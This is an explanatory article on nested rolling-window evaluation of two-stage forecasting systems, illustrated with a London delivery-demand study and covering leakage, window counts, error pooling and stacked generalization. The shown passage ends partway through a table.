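# Rolling-window evaluation of forecasts with nested inner and outer windows

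## Forecast origins, horizons and two-stage forecasting

Rolling-window evaluation measures how accurate a forecasting method would have been in the past. The evaluator picks a date in a historical record, fits the method to earlier data, forecasts the next few periods and compares the forecasts with what happened. The evaluator then moves the date forward and repeats the process. Economists, retailers and electricity forecasters use versions of it.

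In a two-stage forecasting system, several models make forecasts and another model then combines or corrects them. The second-stage model needs past forecasts and their outcomes as training data. Nested evaluation produces this data from a second set of smaller windows within the data before each forecast date.

### Why the test data must come later

A model's fit to the data it was built on is a poor guide to how well it will forecast. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) say out-of-sample tests are valuable because of overfitting. A model with many parameters can fit the quirks of one dataset, so it fits that dataset better than a simpler model does but then tends to do worse on new data. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a checklist of 32 principles, advises against choosing a time-series model by its fit to the sample, and lists this among the principles that readers may find surprising.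 *Sliding simulation* proposed choosing among methods by their accuracy on later data, separately for each number of periods ahead. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a forecasting contest, this approach beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argued that full-sample procedures are simpler and more compelling for comparing models, as opposed to forecasts. This objection does not apply to comparing forecasts, and a firm that runs a two-stage system mostly wants to know about its forecasts.

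Random test sets, which work in many fields, are a problem for time series because they leave training days on both sides of each test day. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) rejects random splits of days for this reason. If Wednesday is in the test set while Tuesday and Thursday are in the training set, the model is filling a gap between known days rather than forecasting. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, add that if all the Sundays happen to land in the test set, the model has no Sundays to learn from. They allow random splits for models that predict a series purely from its own recent values, provided that the behaviour of the series is stable over time and the model's errors show no pattern.

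A bad split between training and test data can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measures this effect in software records rather than a time series proper. The task was to rank lines of code by their risk of removal, scored by concordance, the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file and 0.72 when they tested forward in time. Lines that a programmer adds together tend to be kept or removed together, and a split by file puts such lines in both the training and test sets.

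### Origin, horizon and information set

The evaluator cuts the record at the *forecast origin*, the last moment whose data a forecast may use. The *horizon*, H, is the number of periods ahead the forecaster predicts from one origin. With daily data, an origin on Sunday night and H = 7, the forecasts run from Monday to the following Sunday.

The *information set* is everything available at the origin. It is mostly the past of the series, but it also includes some facts about the future. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, separates input series that stop at the origin from those that extend over the horizon, such as holiday calendars. Today's information set includes the date of next month's bank holiday and a forecast of next month's rainfall issued this morning, but not the actual rainfall.

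It helps to define the forecast origin as an exact time. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they get it on the day it was meant to predict, and the model is effectively a same-day model.

The forecaster fits a model on the *estimation set*. The *validation set* follows it in time, and the forecaster uses it for anything that requires forecasts of periods outside the estimation set, such as choosing a model's settings or training the second stage of a two-stage system. The *test set* is the H periods after the origin and is used only for scoring. The household electricity study reserves the 180 days before its test period for tuning and early stopping, and trains on everything earlier.

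### One origin or many

The simplest design has a single origin near the end of the series, so it yields only one forecast for each step ahead. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that a poor model can then beat a better one merely because of an outlier or a sudden shift in level. In Svetunkov's example, which has 25 observations and a horizon of three, a single origin at period 22 gives one error at each step. Moving the origin forward one period at a time from period 15 to period 22 gives eight errors at each step.

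Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation. Hewamalage and colleagues credit Armstrong and Grohman with one of the first descriptions, in 1972, and Leonard Tashman set it out as a body of practice in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000). Until then, researchers had argued at length about which series to test on and which error measure to use, but had not formally analysed how to run the test itself, so studies were hard to replicate or compare. Tashman considered where to split the series, whether to use one origin or several, and whether to re-estimate the model each time. For individual series, he recommended rolling origins, re-estimated coefficients and more than one test period, partly so that the evaluator would have enough forecasts at each step ahead and the result would not depend on one phase of the business cycle.

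At each origin, the evaluator has to act as a forecaster would have on that date. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) lists the steps in order: reconstruct the information set, keep only the eligible training examples, fit the model, issue forecasts that cannot be changed afterwards, and score them later. Repeating this many times takes computing time, and the early origins may have little data behind them. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that the approach may be unusable with short series.

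In current practice, the number of forecast origins varies with the size of the dataset. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 origins for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. A single origin across thousands of series produces many errors, but they all come from the same period, so Tashman's concern about the phase of the business cycle still applies.

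The household electricity study uses 48 forecast origins on consecutive Sundays. From each origin it forecasts 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 54,720 forecasts for every model configuration. The first and last origins are 329 days apart, so with the 30-day horizon the forecasts span the whole 359-day test period.

### A delivery firm's two stages

Stuart is a delivery platform that connects businesses with independent couriers. It divides London into 117 areas and needs to forecast delivery demand in each area for each half-hour a week ahead, because it uses the forecasts in setting couriers' pay. In *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024) built a two-stage system for this problem.

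In the first stage, ordinary time-series models, called *base models*, forecast each series separately to produce *base forecasts*. One base model repeats last week's value for the same slot. Another, SARIMA, predicts a series from its own past values, past errors and seasonal pattern. In the second stage, a *second-stage learner* takes the base forecasts as inputs and predicts actual demand. The best learner at area level was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training data. Each area has its own forest, whose inputs include the base forecasts for all the other areas.

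In the City of London, where the base model repeated last week's value, half-hourly forecasts for other areas made up almost 40% of the forest's variable importance, a measure of how much each input contributes to the predictions. The forest can also make simpler corrections. If a base model regularly forecasts too high when demand is heavy, the forest can learn to lower the forecast.

Rombouts and colleagues score the results by total absolute error divided by total demand, averaged over the areas. SARIMA's half-hourly forecasts had an error of 0.3118, and the random forest cut it by about a tenth, to 0.2801. With last week's values as the base forecasts, the random forest cut the error from 0.3576 to 0.2762. A second stage does not always help. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, slightly increased the error of the same SARIMA forecasts, to 0.3195, when run with its default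 settings. The evaluation therefore has to cover both stages together, because the accuracy of the base forecasts does not determine the accuracy of the final ones.

### Why one window sits inside another

The forest learns by comparing base forecasts with outcomes. The base models' fitted values are not real forecasts, even though each past period has one to compare with its actual value, because they can depend on later data. The University of New Mexico course slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* give the simple example of a method that forecasts every period with the average of the series. The fitted value for period 5 of a 20-period series is then the mean of all 20 periods, 15 of which come after period 5.

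A second-stage learner trained on fitted values can favor the worse base model. Suppose that two base models forecast a shop's sales. Model A has so many parameters that its fitted values match past sales exactly, but its forecasts for new days are off by 30%. Model B is off by 15% on both past and new days. A second-stage learner trained on fitted values will put all its weight on A, so the final forecasts will be off by 30%. If it were trained on forecasts for days that neither model was fitted to, it would give more weight to B.

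The second-stage learner needs a validation set that lies after the base models' estimation set. Because the learner is trained on the validation set, the final score has to come from a separate, later test set. One validation set of H periods is usually too little to train a learner on, so the forecaster runs the base models from several earlier origins and pools the forecasts. These runs are the inner windows. Each one repeats, on older data, the forecasting task at the outer origin, and the inner windows move with the outer origin.

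Economists used two-stage forecasting before machine learning became the usual choice for the second stage. In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, Stock and Watson forecast 215 monthly US economic series with 49 methods and then pooled the forecasts, in some versions with weights that depended on past accuracy. They used the first 120 observations of each series for the initial estimates. For the next 24 months, the methods made forecasts but the pooling procedures did not. Scoring began after that, so the pooling procedures had past out-of-sample forecasts to use from the first scored month.

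### The notation on a timeline of 20 periods

In the diagram of Rombouts and colleagues' design, E marks a period in an estimation set, V a validation period, F a period in the final fit of the base models, and T a test period.

```
period            1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
inner window 1    E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  V
inner window 2          E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  V
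inner window 3                E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  V
inner window 4                      E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  V
final fit         F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  T  T
next final fit          F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  F  T  T
```

The first outer origin is period 16. The four inner windows before it have origins at periods 8, 10, 12 and 14, and each contributes base forecasts for two periods. The second-stage learner trains on these forecasts, which together cover periods 9 to 16. The evaluator then refits the base models on all 16 periods and uses them to forecast periods 17 and 18. The learner corrects these forecasts, and the evaluator scores the result. An *outer window* consists of the data up to one outer origin and the test set after it, here periods 1 to 18. The outer origin then moves to period 18, and the outer window and its inner windows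 all shift two periods later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Timeline | London, Rombouts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | length of each estimation set | 8 | 140 days |
| H | horizon, and so the length of each validation set and of the test set | 2 | 7 days |
| R | number of inner windows | 4 | 4 |
| N = Q + R × H | length of the data at each outer origin | 16 | 168 days |
| s | step by which the outer origin moves | 2 | 7 days |

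Both sets of windows are *rolling*, meaning they keep their length and drop old data as they move, whereas an *expanding* window keeps its starting point and grows.

### Leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the target that a modeller should not legitimately have. In forecasting, this means using information that was not available at the forecast origin, either in the forecast itself or in any choice behind it. The test is whether a number could have been computed at the origin.

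Putting the data in chronological order does not ensure that a forecast uses only information available when it was made. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) shows that two tests of trading strategies can share the same training and test periods and still differ in the information available to the model at each trade. Stock and Watson used only data up to the forecast date at every step, including parameter estimation, model selection, preliminary tests and the choice of combining weights.

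Nested windows have more than one forecast origin, and each origin limits which data may be used. In the diagram, the base forecast for period 11 has its origin at period 10, so it may use nothing later. The second-stage learner has its origin at period 16, when the outcome of period 11 is known, so it may train on that outcome. If the base forecast for period 11 used data from period 13, it would break the rule at its own origin but not at the outer one. The final score would still be valid, but for a system whose learner had trained on better forecasts than it would get in use. If a forecast of period 17 used data from period 17, the score itself would be too good.

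## How the outer window moves forward

The outer loop repeats a complete forecasting exercise at a series of past dates. For a record whose periods run from 1 to T, it works as follows:

1. Put the outer origin at period t = N, the earliest point with enough history behind it.
2. Run the whole two-stage procedure on periods t − N + 1 to t. This means making base forecasts in the R inner windows, training the second-stage learner on them, and refitting the base models on all N periods.
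3. Forecast periods t + 1 to t + H with the refitted base models, and let the learner correct the forecasts.
4. Store the final forecasts and the outcomes, along with the origin and the number of steps ahead.
5. Move the origin to t + s. If the new test set ends at or before period T, return to step 2.
6. Compute the score from everything in store.

Step 4 keeps the forecasts as well as a score for each window, because different ways of combining errors across windows can rank two methods differently.

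### How many windows a record allows

The outer origins fall at N, N + s, N + 2s and so on. Origin number k is at period N + (k − 1)s, and its test set ends H periods later. That end cannot lie beyond T:

N + (k − 1)s + H ≤ T, so k ≤ (T − N − H)/s + 1

The number of outer windows is the largest whole number k that satisfies this:

**floor((T − N − H)/s) + 1**

Here *floor* means rounding down, and the record must have at least N + H periods. In the 20-period timeline, the formula gives (20 − 16 − 2)/2 + 1 = 2 final fits, as in the diagram.

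The London delivery data of Rombouts and colleagues cover 385 days, from 5 September 2022 to 24 September 2023. With N = 168 and H = s = 7, the formula gives (385 − 168 − 7)/7 + 1 = 31 windows. The first origin is Sunday 19 February 2023 and the last is Sunday 17 September. Rombouts and colleagues also forecast bicycle rentals from Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing system, over the 365 days of 2023. With a horizon and step of one day and R = 28, N is again 140 + 28 × 1 = 168, which gives (365 − 168 − 1)/1 + 1 = 197 windows.

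More windows don't always mean more test data. The 31 London windows cover 217 test days, while the 197 Citi Bike windows cover only 197, because each London window covers a week instead of a day. London's test weeks run from late February to late September, so the London scores leave out the Christmas period, when demand for deliveries drops sharply.

A longer history N leaves fewer outer windows. If Rombouts and colleagues had used 280 days of history at each London origin instead of 168, they would have had 15 outer windows instead of 31. In their benchmark, Shchur and colleagues require only 2H + 1 observations before a series' first window.

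London's numbers divide evenly, but with 390 days there would still be 31 windows, with five days left over. Counting forward from the start of the record would leave the newest five days out of the test. Forecasting software often counts back from the end instead. AutoGluon's *Tasks & Benchmarks*, a tutorial for the software behind fev-bench, shows this on a ten-day series with H = 3 and two windows. The later window tests days 8 to 10, the earlier one tests days 5 to 7, and any days left over at the beginning become extra history.

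The formula counts only complete test sets. Some evaluators keep moving the origin until only one period remains to forecast. *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series* (2026) does this with Japanese mortality data for 1975 to 2023. The first fit uses 39 years, the horizon is ten years and the origin moves one year at a time. The record has room for only one complete test set, but moving the origin to the end gives ten one-year-ahead forecasts, nine two-year-ahead forecasts and so on down to one ten-year-ahead forecast, 55 in all. The extra forecasts are useful, but accuracy at different horizons is then measured over different years. The one-year-ahead score averages over 2014 to 2023, while the ten-year-ahead score uses only 2023.

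### The step and the horizon

The step size determines how often the evaluator scores each period. For a horizon of four and 12 periods after the first origin, the rows below show how many forecasts each period receives under three step sizes.

```
period after first origin    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
s = 4 (3 windows)            1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1  1
s = 2 (5 windows)            1  1  2  2  2  2  2  2  2  2  1  1
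s = 6 (2 windows)            1  1  1  1  0  0  1  1  1  1  0  0
```

When s = H, the test sets lie end to end and every period counts once. The London design uses this setting, which is also AutoGluon's default. However, it can tie the number of steps ahead to the calendar. All the London origins are Sundays, so Mondays are always forecast one day ahead and Sundays seven days ahead. If Sunday's errors are larger, there is no way to tell from these data whether Sundays are harder to predict or are just forecast further ahead. Stuart plans couriers' pay a week at a time, so the London scores match how it would use the forecasts, but they would be a poor basis for a general claim about how accuracy decays with the horizon.

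If the step is shorter than the horizon, the test windows overlap and most periods are forecast more than once. If the London origin moved by one day, there would be 211 windows, and most days would receive seven forecasts, one at each distance from one to seven days. In the household electricity study, which has weekly origins and a 30-day horizon, most days receive four or five forecasts. Overlap requires more computing and gives some periods more weight in the score than others. Nixtla, which makes forecasting software, gives an example with a horizon of 100 and a step of 50, in which two windows test periods 551 to 650 and 601 to 700. The 50 periods in the overlap supply half of the 200 errors although they are only a third of the periods, so an outlier there counts twice. The errors of overlapping windows are also correlated, which any significance test has to allow for.

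A step longer than the horizon leaves some periods unscored. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) uses five origins 427 days apart in a record of 1,818 days from South African wind stations. It tests on the ten days after each origin, so it scores 50 of the 1,718 days after the first. The long step saves a lot of fitting. It also moves each test about two months later in the calendar than the one before, since 427 days is a year and two months. But the study tests no calendar date twice, and ten unusually calm days could change the result.

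### Rolling and expanding outer windows

The London outer window rolls, so every final fit of the base models uses 168 days. With an expanding window, the first fit would also use 168 days, but the last would use 378.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend expanding windows for short series, where every observation is valuable. They expect the choice to make no difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives old data very little weight. Dropping old data may help machine-learning models that predict from recent values and have no other input for time, because they give a training example from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. They also describe a compromise for short series, in which the window expands until it is long enough and then rolls.

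The textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that a rolling window treats the oldest observation inside it as fully informative and the one just before it as worthless, so estimates can jump when an influential observation leaves. Christmas Day 2022 is in the first 16 of the 31 London outer windows and in none of the other 15. An evaluator who sees accuracy change in June should check whether the cause is an event in June or an older observation leaving the window. An expanding window would keep that Christmas throughout, but its weight would shrink as data accumulate.

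The problem with expanding windows is that the amount of training data changes during the test. In the wind-speed study, the first model trains on 80 days and the fourth on 1,105. If the later forecasts are better, the reason may be the extra data or easier test days. In a two-stage system, the evaluator must also decide where the extra data go. Since N = Q + R × H, another week of London data can either lengthen the estimation sets by seven days or add a fifth inner window.

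In practice the two schemes often agree. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026), which tests a method for forecasting many economic series jointly, compares methods under both schemes. The conclusions were identical for the period before COVID-19 and differed slightly for the pandemic and the years after it. This is roughly what one would expect, since the schemes differ only in how much old data they keep, and that matters most when the old data are no longer representative.

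### How long the window should be

A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one includes data from conditions that no longer hold. Suppose a base model forecasts tomorrow's demand by averaging the last W days. Demand varies around its underlying level with a standard deviation of 20 deliveries, and the level rises by half a delivery a day. Noise in the average adds 20²/W to the expected squared error. The days in the window are (W + 1)/2 days old on average, measured from tomorrow, so the forecast lags the true level by 0.5 × (W + 1)/2 deliveries. Outdated data therefore adds the square of that lag to the expected squared error.

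| Window W | Error from noise | Error from outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 57 | 4 | 61 |
| 14 days | 29 | 14 | 43 |
| 28 days | 14 | 53 | 67 |
| 56 days | 7 | 203 | 210 |

All of these are in addition to the 400 from tomorrow's noise, which no window can remove. Two weeks is best here, but if the level never changed, the longest window would always be best.

If σ is the standard deviation and δ is the daily change, the total is roughly σ²/W + δ²W²/4, which is smallest when W³ = 2σ²/δ². In *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017) proved that for regression models whose coefficients change smoothly, the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the length of the record. The formula above gives the same power under their assumption that each coefficient follows a fixed curve stretched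 over the whole record. Doubling T then halves the change per period, so W³ rises fourfold and W by a factor of about 1.6. This stretching is a mathematical device for studying long records, and the growth it implies need not hold for a firm's own data. If another year of data brings another year of change at the same daily rate, the best window in the example stays at two weeks.

A forecaster cannot calculate the best window directly, because that requires knowing the current coefficients. Inoue and colleagues estimate them with a second regression on a longer pilot window. They let the coefficients follow a trend in this regression and take their values at the end of the pilot window. They then choose the W whose forecast comes closest to the forecast from those values. Before doing this, they test whether the coefficients have changed, and they use the full record if the test finds no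 change.

They compared the method with a fixed window of 40 quarters, using quarterly US data and forecasts from 1984 to 2014. For output growth, the method often did better, by 1.3 to 7.7%. For inflation, it hardly beat the fixed window at short horizons, and their stability tests suggest this was because the coefficients in the inflation models had barely changed. It also did worse during the recession of 2007 to 2009, which they attributed to an outlier. So the gains are modest even in a setting where economists have long worried about instability. The method differs from trying many window lengths on the test data and reporting the best. *Out-Of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* warns that repeated tests across window sizes can amount to data snooping.

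Their theory covers a single regression on observed predictors. A second-stage learner's predictors are themselves estimates, which adds a further error. Djogbenou (2026) studies a similar problem in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, where a forecaster condenses a large set of economic series into a few common factors and then uses the estimated factors in a regression. The window length affects the quality of both the factors and the regression, so the method for choosing it has to account for both. In simulations, the adapted method reduced squared forecast errors substantially. Djogbenou does not test it on real data, and it may not carry over to a random forest.

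The two stages of a system can also learn from windows of different lengths. In London and Manchester, the final base models learn from 168 days, but the learner trains on the outcomes of only the last 28. This could matter when demand changes suddenly. On 14 June 2023, demand in Bolton Central, one of the Manchester areas, fell from about a fifteenth of the city's total to about a 250th. Even in the last outer window, 72 of the 168 days come from before the collapse. From the origin of 16 July onwards, however, the learner's validation sets lie entirely after it, so the learner can correct base models that forecast too high. Rombouts and colleagues report that all methods lost accuracy during the shift and that the machine-learning second stages soon returned to their earlier level. They did not vary the window lengths, so the second stage's shorter window is only a plausible reason for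 the recovery.

### One score from many windows

The accuracy measure in the London study, total absolute error divided by total demand, is the *weighted absolute percentage error*, or WAPE:

WAPE = Σ |actual − forecast| / Σ actual

For each series, this pools the errors of all 31 windows before dividing, rather than computing a WAPE for each window and averaging the results. For example, two methods might forecast the same two weeks, a busy one with 1,000 deliveries and a quiet one with 100.

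| | Error in busy week | Error in quiet week | Pooled WAPE | Average of weekly WAPEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 (10%) | 50 (50%) | 150/1,100 = 13.6% | 30% |
| Method B | 160 (16%) | 20 (20%) | 180/1,100 = 16.4% | 18% |

Method A does better when the evaluator pools the weeks, and method B does better when the evaluator takes a simple average of the weekly WAPEs. Pooling weights each week's WAPE by its share of demand, so the busy week counts ten times as much as the quiet one. Pooling is the better summary if each misjudged delivery costs the firm about the same. A firm that has to staff every week properly, including the quiet ones, has some reason to prefer the simple average.

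The average of WAPEs is also distorted when demand in a window is close to zero. If the quiet week had five deliveries instead of 100, an error of 50 would give a WAPE of 1,000% and dominate the average. Some areas of London are quiet, such as Stirling Road, which has no demand in most half-hours. Pooling over 31 weeks makes a tiny denominator unlikely.

Averaging by window and pooling give different results because of the ratio. For plain absolute or squared errors and windows of equal length, they give the same number. Taking square roots makes them differ again. Two windows with mean squared errors of 1 and 9 have root errors of 1 and 3, which average 2, while the pooled root error is √5, or about 2.24.

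Shchur and colleagues average over windows, but their main measure for single-number forecasts divides each window's errors by the average error of a simple seasonal forecast on the data before that window. This denominator is safer because a quiet test window does not shrink it. Rombouts and colleagues report a similar measure as a check on their WAPE results.

The same question comes up when the evaluator combines series. Rombouts and colleagues pool over time within each area, then give all 117 areas equal weight. Westminster therefore counts as much as Romford, the busiest area, which has about twenty times the demand. As a result, their overall WAPE gives more weight to busy periods within an area but not to busy areas within the city.

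When some series have far fewer windows than others, weighting all series equally can give a few windows a lot of weight. *When, Not How Much* (2026), which tested pretrained forecasting models on rare events, found a comparison that reversed when the weighting changed from equal per window to equal per series. The reversal came mostly from 145 windows, most of them in series with only one or two windows. Without those 145 and five similar windows, which together made up 0.4% of all windows, the remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero.

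### What the score estimates

For each set of base forecasts, the London evaluation trains 31 random forests per area, one at each outer origin, or 3,627 in all. The WAPE of 0.2801 for SARIMA with a random forest measures the procedure that produced these forests, not any single forest. At each origin, the procedure takes the latest 168 days, runs the inner windows, trains the forest, refits SARIMA and forecasts a week. Stuart would run it again the day after the test ends and get a new, untested forest.

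Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed their approach to comparing forecasts for this situation, in which models may be wrong and estimation error does not vanish as the record grows. They evaluate what they call the "forecasting method", which includes the model, the way of estimating it and the window of data. A correct model with many parameters can forecast worse than a simpler, wrong one if there is too little data to estimate the parameters precisely. This matters to a forecaster choosing between the two for next month, though perhaps not to an economist asking which model is true. By the same reasoning, a random forest trained on 28 days of base forecasts and one trained on a year of them are different methods and should be scored separately.

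Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, defines the target as the expected loss when both the data in the estimation window and the period to be forecast are random draws from the same process. If the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, every window has the same expected loss, and the average loss across windows is an unbiased estimate of it. Changing the window length, the horizon or the number of periods between refits changes the target.

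The evaluation should therefore refit as often as the firm will. Refitting less often can save much computing with little loss of accuracy, as Zanotti (2025) found for retail sales in *The cost of ensembling*, but the test should then follow the same schedule. Nixtla's cross-validation function trains a model once and applies it to every window unless the user asks for refitting. In its example with four windows of 100 periods, the default trains on the first 300 periods and uses that model for all four windows, whereas refitting trains four models on 300, 400, 500 and 600 periods. Only the score with refitting evaluates a procedure that the firm refits at each origin.

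Tests with an expanding window estimate future accuracy slightly less directly. An expanding London evaluation would average over procedures that use from 168 to 378 days of data, while the next real forecast would use 385. If more data help, the average would understate the accuracy of that forecast. With a rolling window, every test and the next forecast use 168 days.

When the process changes, the average describes the past 31 weeks and applies to the next week only as far as that week resembles them. Even under stationarity, an average over 31 weeks has a lot of sampling noise. Staněk proposes to reduce this noise by using the errors that each fitted model makes on its own training data. These errors are normally too low to use as estimates of future loss, so Staněk gives them weights that add up to zero across windows for each position in the window, which cancels out their overall level.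 The remaining differences show which periods were unusually hard to predict, and this helps to remove chance variation from the test errors. On 100,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, many of them with trends or seasonal patterns that break the stationarity assumption, the method's estimates of future loss had a mean squared error more than 10% lower than that of the usual average.

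## How inner windows build training data for the second-stage learner

The example of the two shop models showed why fitted values make poor training data for the second stage. The standard alternative comes from machine learning.

In *Stacked Generalization*, Wolpert (1992) removes one observation from a dataset, fits every model to the rest and has each model predict the missing outcome. The models were not fitted to that outcome, so their predictions will generally miss it, and the size and direction of the errors are informative. The predictions and the true outcome form one row of a new table. Repeating this for every observation fills the table, and another model is trained on it to predict the outcomes from the original models' predictions. For a new case, the forecaster refits the original models to all the data and passes their predictions to that model.

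Wolpert works through a case with five data points, each consisting of three numbers and their sum. Two models fitted to four of the points predict the sum for the fifth. Repeating this with each point held out in turn gives five rows, each with two predictions and the true sum.

The method also works with a single first-stage model. The second-stage learner then estimates that model's error, and the forecaster adds the estimate to the prediction.

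### How much fitted values flatter a model

A model does not need to match the past exactly for its fitted values to mislead. Suppose that each of n outcomes is a predictable part plus noise with variance σ², and that a forecaster fits a model with p coefficients by least squares. The fit partly follows the noise, and the more coefficients it has, the more noise it can follow. If the model includes everything that matters, its expected squared error is:

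- on the data it was fitted to: σ²(1 − p/n)
- on new outcomes with the same inputs: σ²(1 + p/n)

Fitting noise lowers the model's error on the data used to fit it and raises its error on new outcomes by the same amount, because new outcomes have different noise. With n = 140 observations and p = 35 parameters, the errors are 0.75σ² and 1.25σ², so the error on new outcomes is two-thirds higher. New periods usually have new inputs too, which widens the gap somewhat.

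Let σ² be 100, and call this model A. Model B uses only 7 of A's 35 coefficients. It leaves out some weak but real effects, which adds 10 to its squared error everywhere.

| Expected squared error | Model A (35 coefficients) | Model B (7 coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| On the fitted data | 75 | 105 |
| On new outcomes | 125 | 115 |

A second-stage learner that averages the two forecasts must choose a weight w for A and 1 − w for B. On the fitted data, the expected squared error of the average is 75 + 30(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 1. On new outcomes it is 105 + 20w² + 10(1 − w)², where the second term is the noise from A's 28 extra coefficients and the third is the error from B's omissions. This is lowest at w = 1/3, where the error is 111.7, better than either model alone. A learner trained on fitted values puts all its weight on A and gets an error of 125, which is worse than the 115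 from using B alone.

If one least-squares model contains another, the larger one always fits the data used to estimate them both at least as closely as the smaller one does, so the learner chooses it even if the extra coefficients are useless.

This kind of overfitting is probably a minor problem for the half-hourly demand forecasts of Rombouts and colleagues. Their estimation sets hold 4,760 half-hours per series and their SARIMA models have a few dozen coefficients at most, so p/n is below 1%. The larger problem is the forecast horizon. SARIMA's fitted value for 12:30 on a Friday uses the actual demand at 12:00 that day, which isn't available to a forecast issued the previous Sunday. A learner trained on the fitted values would treat week-ahead forecasts as though they had been issued half an hour ahead.

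The base model that repeats last week's value is an exception. It has no coefficients and uses only week-old data, so its fitted values are the same as its week-ahead forecasts. A firm that used no other base model could skip the inner windows and train its forest on days 8 to 168.

### The four inner windows

Wolpert's held-out observation can come from anywhere in the data. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (2011) describes the more common version, which splits the data at random into several parts and holds out each part in turn, so every observation becomes a row in the table. In forecasting, the estimation set has to come before the held-out observations, so the earliest part of the record provides no rows. In London, only the last 28 of each 168 days provide rows.

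At the first outer origin, day 168 of the London record, the windows are as follows.

| | Fit base models on | Forecast | Dates of the forecast week (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner window 1 | days 1–140 | days 141–147 | 23–29 January |
| Inner window 2 | days 8–147 | days 148–154 | 30 January–5 February |
| Inner window 3 | days 15–154 | days 155–161 | 6–12 February |
| Inner window 4 | days 22–161 | days 162–168 | 13–19 February |
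| Final fit | days 1–168 | days 169–175 | 20–26 February |

Rombouts and colleagues forecast deliveries for 117 areas, the 18 zones into which Stuart groups them, and the city as a whole. Stuart also plans by the hour and by the day, so each of these 136 places has a half-hourly, an hourly and a daily series, for a total of 408. Each inner window requires a base model for every series, and each model forecasts the whole validation week from its Sunday origin. A delivery day has 34 half-hour slots, so a half-hourly series gets 238 forecasts a week. Rombouts and colleagues round the forecasts to whole deliveries and replace any negative ones with zero.

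They then build a separate table for each area. Stuart's demand figures are confidential, so this extract uses invented numbers but follows the study's layout.

| Row | Slot | Origin | Area, half-hour | Area, hour | Area, day | London, half-hour | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Mon 23 Jan, 12:30 | 22 Jan | 6 | 11 | 130 | 1,600 | 8 |
| 216 | Sun 29 Jan, 12:30 | 22 Jan | 3 | 5 | 70 | 1,900 | 2 |
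| 250 | Mon 30 Jan, 12:30 | 29 Jan | 7 | 13 | 135 | 1,650 | 7 |
| 930 | Sun 19 Feb, 12:30 | 12 Feb | 2 | 5 | 65 | 1,850 | 3 |

The full table has 952 rows, one for each half-hour of the four validation weeks. Its 138 input columns are the half-hourly forecasts for all 136 places and the area's own hourly and daily forecasts. Each hourly forecast appears in two successive rows and each daily forecast in 34. Rombouts and colleagues could have used all 408 forecasts as inputs, but small trials on the delivery data showed no substantial gain.

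Each of the random forest's 500 trees takes a random sample of rows from this table and splits them in two by a threshold on one column, such as whether the area's own forecast is above 5. At each split, the tree considers 46 randomly chosen columns and picks the one that best separates high demand from low. It keeps splitting until the groups are small. To make a prediction, the tree finds the group that a new row falls into and returns the average actual demand in that group. The forest then averages the 500 predictions.

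Because the forest returns averages of the outcomes in its four validation weeks, it can never forecast more demand than the busiest slot in those weeks. This is harmless when demand is stable, but in a fast-growing area the forest will tend to pull a correct high forecast down.

After training the forests, Rombouts and colleagues refit the base models on all 168 days and forecast days 169 to 175. These forecasts fill a new table for each forest, with the same 138 columns as before, 238 rows and no outcomes. Each forest uses its table to produce 238 corrected forecasts for its area. Summing these gives the forecasts for longer periods, zones and the city, so all the forecasts agree with one another. Three of the four validation weeks recur at the next outer origin, so the evaluator can reuse their base forecasts.

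### Forecasts made one to seven days ahead

Each London table mixes forecasts with different lead times. Row 12 above comes from an origin one day earlier and row 216 from an origin seven days earlier. Rombouts and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed forecasts have different degrees of uncertainty, since uncertainty usually grows with lead time.

The mixture of lead times matters because the best correction depends on how accurate the forecast is. Suppose the predictable part of demand has a variance of 100 around its average, and the base forecast equals that part plus an independent error with a variance of 11 one day ahead and 43 seven days ahead. The best correction multiplies the forecast's distance from the average by 100/111 = 0.90 for the one-day forecast and by 100/143 = 0.70 for the seven-day forecast. A learner with no information about lead time must use one multiplier for both.

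| Learner's training rows | Multiplier | Squared error, one day ahead | Squared error, seven days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day forecasts only | 0.90 | 9.9 | 35.9 |
| Seven-day forecasts only | 0.70 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
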